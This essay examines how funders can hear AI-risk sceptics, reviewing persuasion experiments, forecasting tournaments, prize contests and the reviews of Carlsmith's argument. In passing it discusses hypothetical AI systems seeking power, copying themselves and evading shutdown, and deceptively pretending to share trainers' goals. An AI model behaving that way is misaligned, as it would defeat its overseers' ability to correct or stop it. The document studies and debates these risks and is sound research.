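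One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether an objection would still apply if the most respected person in the field made the claim. Dietterich's would, because he objects to a loaded question, and it doesn't matter who asks it. Calling AI risk science fiction is less convincing now that Hinton and Bengio believe in it. Boundary work can still be justified. Astronomers are right to exclude astrology, even though doing so also protects their authority. Gieryn's idea can explain why a dispute has become an argument about credentials, but not which side is correct.

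### The comparison with science denial

Yampolskiy goes further and compares AI risk scepticism to climate change denial, adapting language used about the latter to define AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He is more moderate in places, describing sceptics as smart and ethical and accepting that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent AI, since no such system exists to test.

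Some of the resemblance is real, since industries do have reasons to play down the dangers of their products, and some sceptics have used very poor arguments. One such argument, which Yampolskiy takes from Russell, is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

The consensus Yampolskiy cites differs from the one among climate scientists. Climate scientists study the climate whether or not they expect dangerous warming, and they can check their theories against temperature records. Yampolskiy's consensus is mainly that of the AI safety community, which people often join because they already believe AI is dangerous. He also cites open letters, but some of these were broad enough for sceptics to sign. Calling someone a denier for disagreeing with this group assumes that the group is right, which is the point in dispute.

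He is also inconsistent about how much agreement matters. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that this misrepresents the researchers and is irrelevant anyway, because scientific facts do not depend on a vote. This is fair, but it applies equally to the consensus he relies on.

Yampolskiy proposes education as the remedy, because he thinks "a sharp mind" would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But Garfinkel studied the classic arguments closely and became much less worried. A funder who assumes that anyone still unconvinced has not studied enough will never find a critic they consider informed.

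Yampolskiy also repeats a suggestion by the researcher Seth Baum to create "reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. This might discourage some careless remarks, but sceptics cannot be sure in advance which objections others will call misinformation, so the safest option is to say nothing.

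## Experiments that put arguments or opponents in front of people

If Yampolskiy is right that education would cure scepticism, researchers who hear the arguments for AI risk should become more worried. The non-engagement hypothesis predicts only that people who have never studied the question will often change their views, in either direction, when they study it. People with a settled objection should barely change theirs. Several teams have tested this by exposing people to arguments or opponents for between a few minutes and about 100 hours.

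A change of view shows that someone did not hold their earlier opinion firmly, but the new opinion may still be wrong, because people can be talked into mistakes.

### Short readings

Field's survey of AI researchers' familiarity with AI safety included an experiment. Partway through, each respondent spent less than five minutes reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, left out AGI and extinction and served as a baseline. Respondents rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading.

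Respondents became very slightly more worried on average, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance. The WIRED article had much the same effect as the warnings. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their views more than the others did.

Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 per text. With groups that small, a real shift of a third of a point on the five-point scale could easily have gone undetected. A large immediate effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The experiment is also a weak test of the non-engagement hypothesis, because reading an excerpt for five minutes falls far short of engaging with the arguments.

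Some respondents explained what they disliked about the text. One complained that it extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually become impossibly small. This is a specific objection from someone who had only a few minutes to think of it. But it is an objection to forecasts of rapid progress, and a reader could accept it and still think that a misaligned AI would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

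AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a larger test on members of the American public. About 570 people took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again. Ten of the eleven arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The other, a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

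In the main poll, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the overall average of 24%. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some people were probably being polite or not paying much attention, so funders should be wary of reports that an audience found an argument persuasive.

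The first, much smaller poll had listed counterarguments under each argument. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the drop, because estimates tended to rise once it removed them. If so, a few lines of text reversed the effect, and a reader's response to one side's case is a poor predictor of what they would think after hearing both.

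The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst. A commenter suggested that people who started with a higher estimate moved down towards 5%. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", and its respondents had much less technical knowledge than the researchers a funder wants to understand.

### A talk and a debate

An hour-long event produced larger shifts in views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before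 and after the event.

The main question came from AI Impacts' survey of researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. After the event, respondents also said how much they had already heard or read about the arguments beforehand.

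| Prior exposure | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, but the rest of the pattern, in which newcomers moved most, is what the non-engagement hypothesis predicts.

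This result gives less support to the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people unconcerned. The newcomers arrived about as worried as everyone else, and the groups differed only after the event. By then the newcomers were the most worried, and their confidence had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A funder would not normally want to rely on the opinion of someone who had become more worried and more certain after an hour with a leading advocate of the cause.

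Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with such a title are not typical. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic speak for an hour, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The speaker also helped write up the results, although the published breakdown by prior exposure includes the awkward result for the experts.

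In the Munk Debate of June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience who thought it did fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so the sceptics won.

A shift of three points is very weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments were. Suppose that 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 of them in favour. If 80 of those 670 left without voting again and nobody changed their mind, the second vote would be 590 out of 920, or 64%, which is three points lower. The same totals could also result from hundreds of people switching in both directions. Someone who wants their side to win can also vote for the other side first and then switch.

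A yes-or-no vote also fails to record the change when a person's estimate falls from 90% to 55%. Two people who both think the chance of extinction is 2% could vote on opposite sides because only one of them considers that a threat. Audience members may also vote for the better speakers.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far longer in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants had to explain their forecasts and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

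In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 12% and 2.13%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

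This is evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed only because they had never talked. Critics replied that the groups had hardly talked about AI. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion declined as the tournament went on.

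### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents agree in advance on the questions and on the evidence that would settle them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes how it brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

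The institute chose the sceptics from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, it wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, then widened the search to AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. It wanted good collaborators in both groups.

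Besides its role in recruitment, Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended background reading for the sceptics, who also read a series of essays by Karnofsky. One of its experts helped answer the sceptics' questions in seminars. A panel of its researchers would also decide, if the question arose, whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The funder was paying for a test of its own case and giving one side extra help to present it. Any resulting bias should have made the sceptics more worried, so it is unlikely to explain why their views barely changed.

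Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks they each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions became combative.

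| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
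| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six cited the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one clearly cited something like an argument, having reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

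The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought very powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and the sceptics put the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years at 30%. Some of them said even a 1% risk was high. "Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which is also part of AI risk. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think this kind of takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse.

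At the end, the institute asked participants for the best arguments on each side. Sceptics said many separate things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group gave much the same list when describing the sceptics' case. When describing the case for concern, the sceptics mentioned instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

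Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main reason the groups disagreed. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because someone can repeat an argument correctly without having thought hard about whether it is right. The institute also did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, and some said without being asked that their opponents had not.

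### The search for cruxes

The project's other aim was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A useful crux must also have a reasonable chance of going either way. Most had to be answerable by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones, spending ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four.

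Anyone's overall estimate has to equal the average of what they would think after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they consider each answer:

chance of catastrophe = chance of yes × estimate after yes + chance of no × estimate after no

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing this happen would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, not seeing it must lower the estimate to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. The institute scored each question by how far its answer would shift a person's estimate in expectation, using a logarithmic scale so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

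The same equation implies that sceptics cannot expect to change their minds much. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can have at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A funder who asks such a person "What would persuade you?" may hear only about events the person considers very unlikely, which follows from the low estimate and isn't a sign of a closed mind.

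One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would have been slightly less worried if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

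Even this crux may be too ambiguous to settle the disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project asked whether evading deactivation meant starting a new copy when someone stops the old one, or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. Two people could agree on the question now and still disagree in 2030 about whether an AI had evaded deactivation.

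Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have moved their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster gave AI extinction at least a 5% chance. The concerned group would have lowered theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates. The same news would not have moved the median sceptic. A funder who asks only experts it already trusts may therefore collect evidence that does not change the other side's view.

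People were also poor at predicting how they would react. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their estimate to 37%. When the institute allowed an hour for the same question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them had become less worried because of political attention to AI.

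Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted predictions that depend on many steps of reasoning. The concerned group thought humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, so the claim that humans would survive alongside much more capable machines was the surprising one that needed defending. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that worried readers may be disappointed to find "few specific refutations" in the report.

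That is some evidence against the hidden-counterargument hypothesis. The sceptics were articulate and had weeks of paid time and opponents eager to hear them, but they did not reveal a decisive flaw that others had missed. They had studied the arguments but had a general reason for discounting arguments of this kind, and they said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. An AI researcher who shares this attitude might decline to discuss a theoretical case for AI risk but still be willing to examine an experiment.

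### Forecasts that have since resolved

By 2025, answers were available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

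The institute found little evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were more so. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks.

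One of the collaboration's proposed cruxes also concerned mathematics. Participants forecast whether by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was to judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces.

In 2023 the median sceptic gave this historic result in mathematics a 20% chance, twice the median concerned participant's estimate. By both groups' forecasts, it would barely change their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so the result would leave them slightly less worried.

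Such a result might move them more than they expected, because some of them had badly predicted their own reactions to policy. One sceptic said they would take a very different view of later centuries, partly because they expected AI with human-level abilities to take a long time. Faster progress weakens that reason, but it does not affect the argument that killing everyone is hard or the expectation that people would respond to early warnings. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates today and see which reasons they still hold. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030.

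### Volunteers and people who refuse

None of these studies set out to recruit people who had refused to discuss AI risk, and their recruitment methods made such people unlikely to take part. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not respond. The Harvard audience chose to spend an evening hearing a warning about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people who were cooperative and willing to explain their reasoning at length in writing. Critics who think that discussing extinction risk makes it seem more credible would be unlikely to spend eight weeks discussing it in a funder-paid study that used Karnofsky's essays as preparation.

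Unlike researchers who have never considered the question, the collaboration's sceptics had already been through the tournament. Anyone persuaded there to go above 1% would not have qualified as a sceptic, so the group's lack of movement is less surprising. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, which made the project a poor way to find technical objections that only AI researchers would think of.

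The Harvard newcomers and the collaboration's sceptics could therefore both be typical of people like them, if first exposure to the arguments moves many people and further argument moves few. We can't tell from either group what would happen if a randomly chosen AI researcher spent a month on the best arguments from both sides. Gates's interviewees came closest to a random sample of AI researchers, but the interviews lasted an hour at most.

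Some researchers decline only because they are busy. They may well resemble the volunteers, and a large enough fee might persuade them to take part. Researchers who object to the question or the funder would still be missing, however many people volunteered.

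## Paying for criticism: prizes, commissioned reviews and assigned opponents

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. That should have been enough to make entering worth the time of an expert who already had a strong objection. Funders have also commissioned reviews of their own reasoning, and any organisation can appoint someone to argue against its plans. These methods have produced much criticism but little visible change in funders' views.

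### The Future Fund's prize

Beckstead, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to the Future Fund, announced the competition on the Effective Altruism Forum. He published his own probabilities on three questions, and the fund promised money for analysis that changed them by enough. He defined AGI as AI that would transform the economy about as much as a program that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

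| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone develops AGI by 2070, will loss of control cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will someone develop AGI by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will someone develop AGI by 2100? | 60% | 30% | No prize |

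Moving Beckstead's probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% meant cutting the odds from about 0.18 to 0.075. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic therefore needed an argument that he would treat as evidence of about 2.3 to 1 against catastrophe. Getting him below 3% took about 5.7 to 1. A decisive flaw in the case for AI risk would easily have met both thresholds, provided he recognised it.

The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it didn't move any probability past a threshold. Beckstead listed Karnofsky's 2012 criticism among past works that might have qualified. The fund would give at least six awards, worth at least $195,000 in total. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters would look for good entries the fund had passed over and could recommend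 prizes for them.

Beckstead also hoped that the prizes would test the hidden-counterargument hypothesis, which he had heard from people who thought speculation about AI was silly.

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the competition might fail, and they offered many reasons. One pointed out that thresholds reward one-sided writing, because someone with evidence in both directions had a reason to leave out one side. Two entries that each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold might also both miss the main prize. This reader proposed paying in proportion to how far each entry moved him. Another thought it odd to spend so much on persuading one person. Others complained that entrants had to guess which arguments he had already considered and rejected.

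One commenter wrote at greater length about how the fund had responded to earlier criticism. Outside experts had already reviewed several of the Open Philanthropy reports that Beckstead relied on, including one about whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had put the chance of such growth at "Like 0% low". Karnofsky had nevertheless written that his broader view had survived the reviews. The commenter argued that experts who find the subject silly would want to know why earlier criticism had failed before writing more of it, and would disagree with the fund on so many points that they wouldn't know where to begin. Defenders of the reports replied that the reviews were more favourable than the quotations suggested, and that some reviewers objected to the method without giving a different answer.

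The competition was to last three months. One reader thought this would suit people who already had a counterargument in mind or in an unfinished draft, but not people who needed to do new research. The short deadline was a weakness in a contest meant to produce new ideas, but it helped test the hidden-counterargument hypothesis, which is about people who already have counterarguments.

The prize attracted some substantial work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and an essay by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI would change the world without taking it over. Being listed there doesn't prove that the money prompted the work, but Barak is the kind of established researcher Open Philanthropy had struggled to hear from in 2016.

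FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead updated the prize announcement to say that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes. The most generous test of the hidden-counterargument hypothesis therefore ended without showing whether an entry would have changed his mind.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy stepped in within weeks. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that the organisation did not want the serious work many people had already put into entries to go to waste. One of them commented that they would almost certainly not have written their essay, which they did on top of their usual safety work, without a prize or some other payment. They also noticed that a later prize gave them a reason to hold back information so that their entry would look more original,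 though they published it anyway.

The new contest was much smaller. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes, the largest worth $50,000. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees, whose names the organisation kept secret, would judge the essays. Two-thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved.

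This scheme avoided the worst problem with Beckstead's thresholds, because an essay could win by changing a judge's range of uncertainty or by identifying a crux. The judges' initial estimates of the chance of catastrophe also ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so entrants were addressing people with different views.

The contest drew 135 entries, so the prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry. A senior machine learning researcher could probably earn more from a day or two of consulting. The sum is enough to reward people who enjoy the question or hope a funder will notice them, but it would rarely compensate an established expert for weeks away from their own research.

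Most of the winning entries listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) were sceptical of AI risk. David Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its trainers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people probably don't pose an existential risk. Quintin Pope criticised an analogy between human evolution and AI training that some people use to predict a sudden loss of control. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from the record of comparable events, and Alex Bates estimated it from the spread of existing estimates.

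Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared the top tier with Pope for an argument based on interest rates. Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone rich soon, and almost none if they expected it to kill everyone. In either case people would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. Long-term rates were too low to fit either expectation, so the three concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

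Several readers were surprised that this essay won. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already replied that interest rates did not reflect the possibility of transformative AI, so they were weak evidence about whether it was coming. Matthew Barnett questioned whether expecting transformative AI would raise rates, since investors who hoped for longer lives or huge returns might save more. A defender of the essay answered that people with a lot of money at stake had strong reasons to be right. That is fair about markets in general, but it depends on investors having thought about AGI, and in early 2023 most probably hadn't. The essay used investors' lack of concern as evidence, much as Karnofsky had used AI researchers' in 2012.

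### What the judges learned

When asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as moving the judges' views "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the entries were more sceptical than the staff, because the staff had asked for challenges. The announcement said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and found some much more compelling than others, but it did not identify which. Mowshowitz complained that entrants and judges had both worked hard but almost nobody would know what to do with the results.

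A funder can learn something from a contest even if no probability estimates change. But if the funder does not publish what the judges found persuasive, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel was open-minded but heard nothing decisive, or could not be persuaded. Critics would want to know which before deciding whether to enter the next contest.

Soon after the contest opened, Thorstad commented on the announcement to ask for a broader panel, arguing that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists tend to have strong and unusual views about AI. Schukraft replied that he worried about groupthink too. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He also feared that the staff might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview, because they were less familiar with its style and standards of argument.

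He still preferred judges from inside the organisation because the aim was to update the staff's thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. Other commenters agreed. One argued that if Open Philanthropy put a social conservative on the panel, an essay might win by appealing to that judge with arguments the staff did not accept.

Thorstad replied that compelling arguments may differ from the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily fill most of the panel with outside specialists and give entrants at least six months. David Mathers suggested that Open Philanthropy could go further and act on the judgement of a suitably diverse group instead of its own.

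Schukraft's argument is sound if the purpose is to find out what will persuade the staff, but not if it is to find out whether they are missing something, because they may then miss it in the essays too. The Future Fund's superforecaster panel was an inexpensive compromise. Outsiders could flag an entry the funder had overlooked, and the funder could still decide for itself what to believe.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 persuasion tournament, although nobody had submitted the work to its contest. It called the tournament the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but the institute was already a grantee by the time of the award. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

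### Twelve reviews of one argument

Commissioning a review lets a funder choose the critic instead of relying on whoever enters a contest. In 2021 Open Philanthropy sought reviews of a draft report by Joe Carlsmith, then one of its analysts. The draft contained the six-step argument for AI risk that Thorstad later set out. Open Philanthropy used a questionnaire to ask reviewers how probable each claim was, assuming the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith's own probabilities multiplied to about 5%.

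Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, many with Carlsmith's replies in the text. The reviewers included Garfinkel, Soares, Thorstad and other philosophers, as well as people already working on AI safety. The only academic computer scientist was anonymous and put the risk below 0.001%. Another anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, put it at 2%. An economist who specialised in AI wrote a review but declined to make it public.

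The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5%, five were above it, and the median was just under 3%. Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 superforecasters to answer nearly the same questions, and Carlsmith (2023) discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

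| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
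| Humanity loses all power | 40% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The table is more useful to a funder than any single probability because it shows where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims but much less worried about the later ones, so they seem to have expected people to contain dangerous systems. Research on how governments and companies respond to accidents might settle that disagreement, but research on how to align AI would do little to settle it.

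### The couch potato

Garfinkel's objection is probably the sharpest. In his review, one of several headed *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he praised the report's balance but called its treatment of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He gave the example of a couch potato who spends most of the day at home playing video games. This person can make plans, for example by considering a trip to the gym and deciding to stay in, and understands how power works. They therefore meet the report's definition of an agent with strategic awareness, yet they show no sign of trying to take over anything.

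He argued that the word "objectives" makes harmless behaviour look harder to produce than it is. If every objective pushes with extreme force, building a couch potato sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping they cancel out, since one misplaced rocket would send it flying. Real couch potatoes don't seem to depend on such a balance, and a small change in their tastes would not turn them into conquerors.

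Carlsmith answered that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as watching good films and avoiding hassle, and will seek power when it is easy enough. Most, for example, would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He argued that it is harder to build something as unthreatening as a couch potato that also greatly outperforms people at science, hacking and persuasion, because it would have far more ways to achieve its objectives. But he granted that some people who are very good at science are otherwise like couch potatoes, so he did not find it hard to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more inclined to seek power.

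That concession matters more than the jumping jacks. The case for AI risk needs a reason to expect that greater ability will bring more dangerous behaviour, and Carlsmith accepted that in people it doesn't have to. He could still say that nobody had shown how to make machines more able without making them more dangerous. The exchange turned a general doubt about instrumental convergence into a question researchers can study, which is about as much as a funder can hope for from a review.

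Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the risk at 0.5% for a different reason. He saw society as many badly behaved agents that keep one another in check, citing China and Amazon as powerful agents whose goals differ from everyone else's. He argued that a misaligned AI would likewise face rival AI systems, armies and governments that could destroy its data centres. For it to overcome all of them, many different systems would have to fail in the same way.

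Carlsmith replied that rival AI systems might check one another without protecting people. Humans compete fiercely, and no single human has conquered the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He added that many systems might fail together, because if nobody has discovered how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

Soares thought Carlsmith far too optimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the steps in a three-step version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He also objected to splitting the prediction into many steps, because this can push the answer down, a problem he and others call the "multi-stage fallacy". People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid giving any step a very high probability, and the small errors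 multiply. For example, six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%.

The superforecasters' estimate depended on the method. Multiplying their median probabilities for the six claims gives about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

### How far Carlsmith moved

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, although most of the published reviewers had given less than 5%. He did not attribute the change to the reviews. He may have had good reasons for it, but after a dozen reviews, the estimate of a funder's analyst had not moved towards the middle of expert opinion.

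The superforecasters moved him "somewhat" in their direction. He gave three reasons for not moving further: their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on long-term questions was unproven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also saw little reason to defer to forecasters on the last claim in the argument, which he considered largely a matter of ethics.

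But he recognised that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. How much less depended on what he had expected them to say, and he admitted that he had not written down a forecast beforehand. A funder could write down its own forecast before any review arrives. This would take an hour and make it harder to decide afterwards that an unwelcome result was what everyone had expected.

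### Devil's advocates

A funder that can't attract outside critics might ask an employee to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues have compared devil's advocacy with sincere disagreement. In their first study, the people making a decision did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Hearing the advocate mainly led them to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas Nemeth had found that sincere dissent makes people consider more sides of a question.

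Groups may not take a devil's advocate seriously because they suspect an act. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by varying what groups knew about the advocate's own opinion. Some groups didn't know it, some knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, and others knew that the advocate disagreed. A sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three kinds of advocate. Even advocates who believed their argument had less effect when the group knew they had been assigned to make it.

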